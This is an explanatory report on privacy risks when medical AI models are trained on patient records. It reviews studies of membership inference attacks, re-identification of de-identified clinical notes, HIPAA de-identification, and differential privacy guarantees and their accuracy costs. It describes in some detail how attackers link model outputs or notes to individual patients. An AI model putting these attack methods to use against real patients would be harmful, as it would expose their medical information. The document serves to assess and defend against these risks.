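A real attacker would rarely know the exact wording of a training question, so the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo write up to three paraphrases of each pair, keeping the medical facts unchanged, and averaged the model's loss over them. The AUROC was 0.540 and the attack identified 1.59% of training pairs, practically the same as with the original wording, so the faint signal did not depend on that wording. Whether a strong signal would also survive paraphrasing is unknown, because this test had only a faint one.

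Nemecek and colleagues describe their study as work in progress. They used no reference models, and because a reference model strengthened the attack on BERT, the true risk from Llemr could be much higher than 0.54 suggests. They also scored question-answer pairs individually, whereas an attacker could combine several pairs about one patient.

The choice of comparison records can also distort such tests in the other direction. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after a model's release to test membership inference. In all six, the texts inside and outside the training data differed so much that a simple program could tell which were which from their words, without using the language model. An attack can therefore score well by recognising a topic or period rather than detecting memorisation. Nemecek and colleagues used the developers'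 own division of the data, but acknowledge that they did not assign records at random themselves.

### The risk to individual patients

A single AUROC for a whole dataset does not show how the risk is distributed among patients. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk patient by patient, using seven datasets. It tested diagnostic and predictive classifiers, which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers, rather than language models.

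| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Malignant, benign or not a tumour |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | Eye diseases |
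| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 100 others. The team compared the confidence of the two groups and calculated an AUROC for each record:

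AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀))

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the log-odds from models trained on the record, and m₀ and v₀ are the same for models trained without it. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the X-ray example, the means are two units apart and both variances are 1, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. This means that if we picked one model from each group at random, the one trained on the X-ray would give the higher log-odds about 92 times in 100. But when the X-ray was in the training data, an attacker who accepted a 1% false alarm rate would detect it only about 37% of the time.

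A patient's score was the highest among her records, because identifying one record is enough to identify her. Taking the highest of several estimates favours those that are high by chance, but with 100 models on each side, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is only about 0.04, so chance cannot explain scores close to 1. The score also assumes that the attacker has the patient's most exposed record.

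The team found a small group of highly vulnerable patients in every dataset, and the attack was almost perfect for some patients. But its AUROC was close to chance when they evaluated it the usual way, by pooling all the records.

The average score can be close to chance even when an attack reliably identifies a few patients. Suppose ten of a dataset's 10,000 patients have a score of 1.0 and the rest have 0.5. The average is 0.5005. A developer who saw only this average would conclude that the attack does not work, although it works every time for ten people. Researchers often look for serious leaks by counting only the records that an attack catches at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, but Knolle and colleagues found that the problem remains even then. They want privacy audits to report results for individual patients.

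In initial experiments, the team assigned individual records at random, so a model could train on one of a patient's X-rays and not on another. This underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records. The team then kept each patient's records together. Notes copied from visit to visit would probably cause the same problem in a test of a clinical language model.

#### How realistic the attack is

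Knolle and colleagues used the 200 models to measure how much information leaks, but a real attacker would have fewer resources. They therefore also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR, using a single downloaded reference model. The AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.65. They took the training records from one hospital and the comparison records from the other, so the attack may have worked partly because a model is more confident about images from its own hospital. They accept that this makes these AUROCs hard to compare with their main results, but point out that a real attacker would often face such differences too.

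When the attacker had only part of a record, the attacks were generally less successful, but some patients still had high scores and remained exposed. For the electrocardiograms, the team kept only one of the twelve leads. For the emergency department data, they kept only age, sex, main complaints, vital signs, and triage ratings for pain and urgency. An acquaintance might know someone's age and complaint, but would rarely know their exact blood pressure and temperature on arrival.

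The attack needs only one query about the target record, so rate limits do little to stop it. Hiding the model's probabilities would remove the signal this attack uses, but doctors may need those probabilities to judge how far to trust a prediction.

#### Larger models

More powerful models exposed more patients. For the skin images, no patients had a score of at least 0.95 with the smallest model, compared with about 1 in 10,000 with a larger model of the same type. With a vision transformer, a different and much larger type of model, the share was about 1 in 1,000, and it rose to about 1 in 10 when the transformer processed images at twice the width and height. The pattern on CheXpert was similar, though the attack was less successful overall.

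Model size alone doesn't explain this increase, since the last and largest jump came from using more detailed images in the same type of model. The team also trained the larger models with settings tuned for the smallest ones, so they may have memorized more than they would have with better settings. The skin dataset does not identify patients, so the team counted each image as a separate person.

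#### Unequal risk between patient groups

Knolle and colleagues next compared the 1% of records with the highest scores to the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, the share of records from Black patients was 31% higher in this group than overall. The share was 18% higher for patients with cancer and 126% higher for patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Roughly 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were therefore in the top 1%.

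The differences were largest in the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were over-represented by 1,179% among the most exposed 1% of records, so about one in eight such images was in that group. The team had trained the models to predict breast density and had never given them the tumour findings. Images of extremely dense breasts, which are uncommon, were also over-represented, by 755%.

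This is probably because a model can learn common kinds of record from many examples but has to rely more on individual records for unusual ones. Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset accounted for most of the large excesses in risk. But group size was only weakly to moderately correlated with risk, so it doesn't fully explain the differences. In the mammograms, differences between racial groups may reflect differences in breast density. The figures are rankings of records within a dataset, so they do not show how many people in each group an attacker could identify with confidence.

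#### Training with differential privacy

The team tested one defence, differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the model. Smaller values of a setting called epsilon give stronger protection. In models of electrocardiograms and mammograms, patients' scores fell as epsilon fell.

Differential privacy also implies a ceiling on the AUROC of any such attack, and most scores stayed below it. At an epsilon of 1, which is strong protection, the scores for some patients exceeded the ceiling. This is consistent with the guarantee, which was record-level, so the ceiling applied to a single record and these patients had contributed several. Knolle and colleagues conclude that fully protecting everyone requires patient-level protection, which covers all of a patient's records together.

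*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this. The team trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on later ones. Training on a patient's old electrocardiograms still changed the predictions for many new ones under record-level protection, even at an epsilon of 1, but for at most two under patient-level protection at any strength tested. The team achieved patient-level protection crudely, by keeping only one record per patient.

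The follow-up also suggests that an attacker may not need the training record itself to tell that a patient was in the training data. In some cases, training on a patient's electrocardiogram changed predictions for another that the same patient had more than 25 years later. Such changes can harm care, because the models were more likely to miss a new condition in patients whose earlier records they had trained on. However, the team detected the changes by comparing 100 models with 100 others, which can reveal differences far too small for an attacker with a single model to use.

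### What carries over to language models

The point about averages is arithmetic, so it holds for any model, but the percentages don't carry over from classifiers to language models. A classifier gives a few probabilities per record, while a language model gives one for every word, so an attacker has more information to use. However, large language models often train only once on each passage, and on far more text, which makes the attacker's task harder.

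*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that attacks on pretrained models often fail partly for this reason and partly because texts inside and outside the training data are so similar. The attacks may also have failed because they were weak, so in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text for a stronger attack. Their largest models had about one billion parameters. The AUROC stayed below 0.7 after a single pass through a typical amount of data, but in one model it rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth.

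The effect of model size was less consistent than it was with the skin images. When the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the attack worked better on a model with 85 million parameters than on one with a billion. When all the models were trained on the same amount of text, it worked better on the larger ones. A hospital is closer to the second case because it has a fixed number of notes.

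Passages from late in training were also easier to detect. Patient notes are therefore more exposed in continued pretraining and fine-tuning, where they come last and are often repeated. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested an attack on models fine-tuned on news articles. It identified 99% of the training passages of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model at a false alarm rate of 1%. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, it identified 17.6%. The attack needs the probabilities of individual words and, as a reference, the public model from which the developer started. An attacker would have both if a hospital fine-tuned a public model and published the weights.

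These results come from ordinary text, so they are only indirect evidence about patient notes. Even so, together with the AUROC of 0.90 on clinical BERT models, they make it unlikely that the near-chance result on Llemr is typical of fine-tuned clinical models under strong attack.

A membership test cannot replace an extraction test. Of the 1,000 passages that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a model trained on a passage even when the model is very unlikely to write it out.

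Knolle and colleagues believe their method would work on generative models with little change, and Knolle told Physics World that he plans to study such models in healthcare next. The main obstacle is cost, because training 200 models like the one-billion-parameter Lang1 would cost about $36 million. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so a hospital could more easily measure the risk it adds for each patient, provided the hospital trained enough models. Hayes and colleagues found that, for many passages, an attack's judgment of whether the passage was in the training data changed with the random order of that data. Testing a single model could therefore miss patients whom an attack on another training run would expose.

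## Does removing identifiers before training protect patients?

De-identification means removing or replacing the details that identify a patient before using or sharing the data. A model trained on de-identified notes can still memorize and reproduce them, but that text should no longer reveal whose notes they were. De-identification helps most against attackers who know a patient's name and little else. It helps much less against someone who already has part of the patient's note, and it does not stop membership inference.

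### The two methods under HIPAA

HIPAA gives hospitals two methods for de-identifying patient records, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. The legal text is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR).

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. They include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital removes any location more specific than a state, though it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It cuts dates down to the year and groups all ages over 89 as "90 or older". The last kind is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

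The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), a hospital fails this condition if, for example, it knows that a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, or that the press reported the patient's unusually large multiple birth. But knowing about research on re-identification does not count as actual knowledge, so a hospital can read the studies below and still rely on Safe Harbor.

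The same rules apply to free text, where they are harder to follow. HHS allows a hospital to keep the words "Newark, NJ" in a note if it is unclear whether they refer to the patient's address, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. The hospital may also keep doctors' names.

Under Expert Determination, someone with statistical expertise decides whether the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The expert typically asks which details stay the same over time, which outside sources list them alongside names, and how many people share each combination. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, gender and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. The expert then removes details or makes them less specific, and checks the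 risk again.

HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk. The expert judges the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, so an analysis done for a few approved researchers would not cover a public download. Some experts put an end date on their certification because technology and outside data change.

According to HHS, both of HIPAA's de-identification methods leave a very small risk that patients can be identified. HIPAA no longer protects the data once it is de-identified, but whether a model's weights are also exempt is a separate legal question.

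### Finding identifiers in notes

The simplest software for removing identifiers searches each note for patterns, such as the format of a phone number, or for the patient's name as it appears in hospital records. Other programs learn from examples labeled by people, which helps them tell the month May from a person named May. A hospital can also instruct a large language model to replace every identifier in a note.

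Researchers score de-identification tools on recall, the share of identifiers the tool finds, and precision, the share of flagged items that are identifiers. Low recall exposes patients because identifiers stay in the records, and low precision means the tool also deletes clinical information it has wrongly flagged.

Even software with high recall leaves many identifiers in a large collection. Suppose a hospital has 378,000 notes, about as many as Ronaghi and colleagues used, with 20 identifiers in each. Software that finds 99% of these 7.56 million identifiers misses about 75,600. If the misses are random, about 18% of notes contain at least one missed identifier, and a patient with 14 notes, the average in that collection, has a 94% chance of at least one in their record.

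De-identification software tends to miss the same unusual names or formats repeatedly. This would affect fewer patients than the same number of random misses, but a missed identifier could recur throughout a patient's notes. Many missed identifiers, such as a single appointment date, would also be fairly harmless on their own.

Three recent studies indicate how well current tools find identifiers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, compared language models with older tools on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. The notes contained about 53 identifiers each, 72% of them dates. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined several detectors in a system that sends no text off-site. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*,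 reviewed earlier research and ran their own tests on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and referral letters to rheumatologists.

| Study | Notes | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | Children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Palacios and colleagues | Children's cancer notes | TiDE, a Stanford program | 75.9% | about 80% |
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Language model, rules and trained detector | 98.9% | about 54% |
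| Burkin | Nursing notes | Language model and rules | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Aghakasiri and colleagues | Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Aghakasiri and colleagues | Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 94% | 73% |

Results depend heavily on the notes, so these figures don't show which tools are better. TiDE found only 76% of identifiers in the cancer notes but about 97% in 49 neurology notes from the same hospital. In Burkin's tests on discharge summaries, the system with all three detectors found 95.3% of identifiers, over 20 percentage points more than a Stanford tool. But almost all of that difference came from one group of artificially generated names, and both tools found more than 99% of the other identifiers.

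Aghakasiri and colleagues found the same problem across the research they reviewed. Studies used different notes, many of them private, and reported different measures. Some reported mainly accuracy, the share of all words a tool classifies correctly, which can make a poor tool look good. In their own test on discharge summaries, the program Deidentify was 98% accurate but missed 17% of the identifying words. Fewer than 5% of the words were identifying, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 95% accurate.

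The usual measures also count all wrongly removed words equally, although losing a drug name matters far more than losing "the". A model trained on notes with missing clinical terms could learn less about medicine, and a hospital would not see this loss in a recall figure.

The human annotations used to measure recall can be wrong too. In the Texas study, the language models flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and confirmed that all were identifiers. After the team corrected the annotations for those ten notes, Claude's recall on them fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Most of the added identifiers were abbreviations and names for hospitals, buildings and operating rooms, which reveal where a patient was treated rather than who the patient is.

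Better instructions largely solved this problem. When Palacios and colleagues told the model to look for such local names, its recall on the corrected notes rose to 98.0%. They wrote the instructions after studying errors in the same set of notes, so the gain might be smaller on other notes. But a hospital can write similar instructions for its own abbreviations before it trains a model.

### Hiding the identifiers that software misses

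If software replaces every name it finds with the label "NAME", any name it misses is obviously real. Realistic substitutes avoid this problem because a reader cannot easily tell a substitute from a name the software missed. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system in which TiDE finds the identifiers and a second program replaces them with invented names and random addresses.

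The way a program chooses substitutes affects how easily a reader can spot a real name it missed. Many programs use the same substitute for a name throughout a document. If a note calls a patient Sara nine times and Sandy once, Sandy is probably her real name. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*. Each time a name recurs, their program has a 50% chance of reusing the last substitute and otherwise picks a new one. The note then contains several names that each appear a few times, so a real name that appears once doesn't stand out.

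They simulated this on notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, assuming that software had missed 0.1% of the most identifying details, such as patients' names and record numbers. They also assumed that an attacker would recognise a real identifier only if it appeared more often than any substitute. Under these assumptions, 27.1% of documents had a recognisable leak with consistent substitutes, compared with 0.1% with the new method. The new method's advantage shrank when the software missed more details.

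Real attackers may have other clues. In a "parrot attack", the attacker runs similar detection software on the published text and looks at what that software fails to flag, since the hospital's software probably missed the same things. Osborne and colleagues cite research suggesting that machine learning could expose about two-thirds of the missed identifiers. People do much worse at this. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which readers, even clinicians looking at their own notes, found it nearly impossible to spot the real identifiers.

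These studies concern people or software examining the notes themselves. Training a model on the notes could weaken the protection, because models are more likely to memorize repeated text. Osborne and colleagues' program picks new substitutes for each document, so a patient with 14 notes gets a different set of false names in each. If the program misses her real name in a paragraph that her doctor copies from visit to visit, the model sees that name repeatedly while the false names change, and is more likely to memorize it. Using the same substitutes in all of a patient's notes would reduce this problem but would make a missed real name easier to spot in the text. No one has measured the size of either effect.

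### Linking a note to a person

Even perfect removal of identifiers leaves clinical notes with many quasi-identifiers, which are details that can identify a patient when combined, though not alone. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how far such details can lead an attacker. They collected 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone and removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used program. The attack had two stages. First, they trained BERT models on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict six attributes:

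- the patient's sex
- the patient's borough
- whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area
- whether the patient had public or private insurance
- the year of the note
- the month of the note

In the second stage, the attacker predicts these attributes for a new note, searches a database of named patients for everyone who matches, and picks one at random. The chance of naming the right patient is:

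chance of success = (chance that the matching group includes the patient) × 1 / (size of the group)

For example, if the group includes the right patient 30% of the time and contains 100 people, the attacker's chance of success is 0.3%. The attacker can accept several values for an attribute, such as the three most likely boroughs. This makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also larger.

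The models predicted all six attributes better than chance. They got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time, while the month was the hardest to predict. For borough, the AUROC was 0.78 on de-identified notes, compared with 0.83 on the original notes and 0.59 when the model saw only the diagnosis. Philter may have missed some place names, which would have made the borough easier to predict. Using only the diagnosis avoids this problem, but the diagnosis predicted borough only weakly.

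Predicting a patient's attributes is very different from identifying the patient. Safe Harbor lets a hospital leave in the patient's sex, type of insurance and the year of the note, so a model that predicts these does not undo de-identification. Even if a model correctly predicts the patient's borough, hundreds of thousands of people could still be the patient.

The attacker's chance of picking the right person was at most 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. This was 37 times the 0.0091% chance from guessing the most common value of each attribute. The test set had about 17,000 patients, so at that rate the attacker would correctly identify about 58 of them and misidentify the rest, with no way to tell which matches were right.

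Jiang and colleagues consider 0.34% a conservative estimate because a real attacker could narrow the group with social media or an AI agent that searches the web. This is plausible, especially since their BERT models were tiny by current standards. Palacios and colleagues cite a case in which a researcher used news reports to match 35 of 81 named people to their records in Washington State hospital data. The data had no names or street addresses but included ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor would have shortened or removed.

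In other ways, the test made the attack easier. It assumed the attacker had a database of every patient, with their insurance type and the dates of their notes. A voter list contains neither of those details, so the attacker would need something close to the hospital's own records.

Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% success rate to the 278 million people in US cities and conclude that accepting this risk would expose more than 800,000 of them. This doesn't follow, because the rate depends on the size of the database. With ten times as many similar people to search, each matching group would be about ten times larger, so the chance of picking the right person would be about a tenth as high.

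The team concludes that de-identification cannot be perfect, because the medical content that makes notes useful is also related to the patient's identity. They want stricter access controls for riskier data and want hospitals to tell patients that de-identification only reduces risk. They also argue that models fine-tuned on de-identified notes need the same privacy precautions as the notes. Their experiment supports the claim that some risk remains, but they attacked the notes directly. Someone attacking a model would have to extract a note before trying to link it to a person.

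### Membership inference after de-identification

Removing names does little to stop membership inference, because the attack uses the model's response to the whole record. An attacker who has a patient's original note can remove the identifiers and test whether the model was trained on the rest.

In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, using 8,066 de-identified summaries from MIMIC-III. They then tried to identify which notes were in the training data from the probabilities the model gave to 50 common codes. This attack had an AUROC of 0.79, and the share of training notes it flagged was 47 percentage points higher than the share of other notes it flagged.

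They then tried synthetic notes, extracting key phrases from each real note and having GPT-3.5 write a new note around them. A coding model trained on these notes performed almost as well as one trained on the same number of real notes, but it was almost as vulnerable to the attack, whose advantage was 32 to 35 percentage points, compared with 37 for the real notes. This isn't surprising, because each synthetic note repeated many phrases from one real patient's note. The result is weak evidence about synthetic notes that follow individual records less closely.

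Sarkar and colleagues designed their attack to measure the worst case. They trained it on the target model's responses to notes already known to be in or out of the training data, and an outsider would rarely have such notes. They did not train a model on identifiable notes for comparison, so their results do not show whether de-identification reduced the risk. They discuss an earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis, in which membership inference worked about equally well whether the training notes contained real names or substitutes.

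### The case for de-identification

Defenders of de-identification argue that real attacks are rare. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one of the six involved data that met an existing de-identification standard, and that attack identified 0.013% of the people. Ford and colleagues also know of no report of anyone using MIMIC-III to re-identify or harm a patient, although thousands of researchers have had access to it for years.

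This evidence is reassuring but limited. The review dates from 2011, long before current language models, and a patient might never find out that an insurer or ex-partner had identified them. MIMIC-III's users have also signed an agreement, which people who download an open model may not have to do.

Defenders also point out that linking a record to a person requires outside data. HHS lists three conditions: the record must be distinctive, another source must connect the same details to a name, and the attacker must have a way to match the two. An attacker who extracts "58-year-old man with HIV" from a model has met none of them. The extracted text could identify the patient if it contains a detail that a neighbour or a newspaper reader would recognise.

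For model release, the main benefit of de-identification is that it breaks the link between a leaked fact and a name. Safe Harbor removes most of the appointment details that made Ronaghi and colleagues' attacks so much more successful, including the patient's name, date of birth and visit date. A model trained on the remaining text would have far less information to connect an appointment reminder with the right patient. De-identification should therefore block much of the threat from these attacks, but Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on identifiable notes, so they did not measure how much.

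De-identification leaves the clinical wording unchanged, so someone who has a fragment of a patient's note can get around it. Me-LLaMA, for example, reproduced passages from MIMIC-III notes that contained no real names. If the attacker already knows whose note the fragment comes from, they also know which patient the rest of the passage describes.

Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk of re-identification from de-identified text is very low, but they assume that the text stays in a secure research environment. They estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get access to the text. They put the third close to zero because the people who run such environments vet researchers and can stop them from bringing in other data. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't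 vet the people who download them or stop those people from using other data alongside the model.

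## What does differential privacy guarantee for patients, and what does it cost?

Unlike de-identification, which changes the notes, differential privacy changes the training procedure. It limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who already has part of the patient's chart. However, it is strong only when the privacy parameter, epsilon, is small, and in several clinical experiments small epsilons made models much less accurate.

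### The definition

Take two collections of patient records, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. Training involves chance, so a training procedure M could turn either collection into many different models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

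Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε (epsilon) is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 2,981 when it is 8.

An outcome can be anything that follows from the model. Suppose an insurer queries a model about a woman and, without her record in the training data, there is a 1% chance that the answers would lead it to raise her premium. At an epsilon of 1, including her record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, plus delta.

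Delta covers rare failures, and developers should set it far below one divided by the number of records. For example, a procedure that publishes each of 1,000 notes in full with a probability of 1 in 1,000 satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.001, yet it publishes one patient's note on average.

The guarantee also covers whatever anyone later does with the model, including attacking it with methods that haven't been invented yet. This property, called post-processing, makes differential privacy especially attractive for open weights. The guarantee stops applying only if someone trains the model on the same patient's data again.

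### How private training works

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to improve the predictions. The standard private method, DP-SGD, modifies this procedure:

1. The program picks each batch at random, so an outsider cannot know which steps used a given record.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example, instead of one for the whole batch.
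3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.6 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, divides by the batch size, and updates the weights.
5. A program called a privacy accountant works out the total epsilon for all the steps together.

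Without clipping, an unusual record could change the weights so much that no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect. The total epsilon rises with the number of training steps and falls when more noise is added or when each record has a smaller chance of entering a batch.

Small changes in noise can have large effects on epsilon. When Jagannatha and colleagues trained BERT with differential privacy for one pass over MIMIC-III, a noise level σ of 2 gave an epsilon of 0.22, a level of 1 gave 0.63, and a level of 0.1 gave 403.

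The amount of noise added in each training step does not depend on the batch size, so the noise distorts the model's updates less when batches are larger. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, using batches that averaged about 518,000 text sequences. Few hospitals have the data or the computing power for batches of that size.

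### What epsilon means for an attacker

The evidence in a membership inference attack is a likelihood ratio, which differential privacy caps at e^ε when delta is 0. If the attacker starts with even odds, the chance of guessing correctly is therefore at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The table gives this ceiling and two others that follow from the same cap.

| Epsilon | Highest likelihood ratio | Correct guesses, starting from even odds | Training records caught at a 1% false alarm rate | Highest final probability, starting from 1% |
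|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 55% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker can gain some evidence but can rarely be sure of anything. At 8, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that is almost always right. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. But a developer who reports an epsilon of 8 has proved very little and needs other evidence that the model is safe.

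### Protecting a note or protecting a patient

Differential privacy protects one record, so the strength of a patient's guarantee depends on what the developer counts as a record. If each note is a separate record, a patient with many notes gets a much weaker guarantee. When delta is 0, an epsilon of 1 per note gives a patient with 20 notes an epsilon of 20. That caps the likelihood ratio at about 485 million, which is too high to protect the patient in practice.

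When delta is nonzero, the standard rule for k notes gives an even weaker guarantee, because it multiplies epsilon by k and replaces delta with k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. For 20 notes, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the new delta is about 3,570. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound guarantees nothing. More precise accounting can give a tighter bound, but a developer has to calculate it before claiming to protect patients.

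Jagannatha and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using at most 50 passages per patient. Under the standard rule, their most private BERT model still has an epsilon of 11 per patient, up from 0.22 per passage, and a delta above 1.

For patient-level protection, the training program randomly samples patients instead of notes, computes one gradient from all or a limited selection of each patient's notes, and clips that gradient. A patient with 200 notes then has no more influence on a training step than a patient with two. A simpler option is to keep one note per patient, but this discards data. Another is to merge each patient's notes into a single training example, but the merged record may be too long for the model to process at once.

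Patient-level protection reduces accuracy more than note-level protection because there are fewer patients than notes to average the noise over. Even a batch containing all 387,144 of NYUTron's patients would be smaller than VaultGemma's average batch.

The protected unit can also be smaller than a note. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, while discharge summaries in MIMIC-III average about 3,000 tokens, or about three sequences. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in Google's training data, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. About half the text in hospital notes is duplicated, so if repeats were counted this way, a diagnosis copied from visit to visit would have far less protection than the stated epsilon implies.

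### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits only how much including a patient's data in training can affect what a model reveals. It does not stop the model from learning patterns in the population. If thousands of notes link a combination of medicines with HIV, the model will learn the link, and someone who knows that a neighbour takes those medicines can infer his diagnosis. The neighbour faces this risk whether or not his record was in the training data. Preventing such inferences would also remove much of the medical knowledge that makes the model useful. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a set of slides by Near, Darais and colleagues on federal guidelines, accordingly includes learning useful information about the population in its description of a privacy-preserving analysis.

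Facts that appear in several patients' charts also get less protection. A newborn's chart may record the mother's HIV status, and the charts of three siblings may mention the same inherited mutation. Patient-level protection hides one chart's contribution, but the same fact can still influence the model through the others. A surgeon's name that appears in thousands of charts gets practically no protection.

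The guarantee also excludes data that the developer used outside the private step. If a hospital pretrains a model on its notes in the ordinary way and then fine-tunes it privately, the fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized earlier. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security. Patient details can also enter through the prompt, or through a vocabulary built from the notes. Google built VaultGemma's vocabulary without differential privacy.

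### Accuracy in clinical experiments

In the earliest of these experiments, Jagannatha and colleagues measured how well BERT predicted hidden words in MIMIC-III notes it had not trained on. The loss (lower is better) was 3.49 for general BERT and 0.59 after ordinary training on other MIMIC-III notes. When training added enough noise for an epsilon below 1, the loss was at least 5.65, which is worse than general BERT with no clinical training. Every private model that improved on general BERT had an epsilon of more than 403.

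Later teams started with better general models and usually updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which reduces the total noise. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small BERT-type models to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures, in chest X-ray reports. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) used a one-billion-parameter Llama model to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries.

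Both studies report F1, which combines recall and precision in a score from 0 to 1. The table shows each study's results at its highest epsilon.

| Study | Task | Private method | Stated epsilon | F1 without privacy | F1 with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Findings in X-ray reports | DP-SGD with LoRA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Dufour and Duncan | Diagnosis codes | DP-SGD with LoRA | 6 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
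| Dufour and Duncan | Diagnosis codes | Distillation | 6 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Dufour and Duncan | Diagnosis codes | Synthetic notes | 6 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A radiology report often describes a finding in a standard phrase that recurs in thousands of other reports, so the model can learn it without relying on any one of them. Assigning codes to a hospital stay requires more varied evidence. The X-ray result may also be inflated, because a program rather than a doctor extracted the correct answers from the same reports, and the score includes credit for findings correctly marked absent. Without privacy, updating all the weights instead of using LoRA raised F1 to 0.96, so the private method's full loss in F1 was more than one point.

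In their coding experiments, Dufour and Duncan used only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about 17% of the average text, and trained each model only once. At an epsilon of 2, their best private model scored 0.26, half the score without differential privacy.

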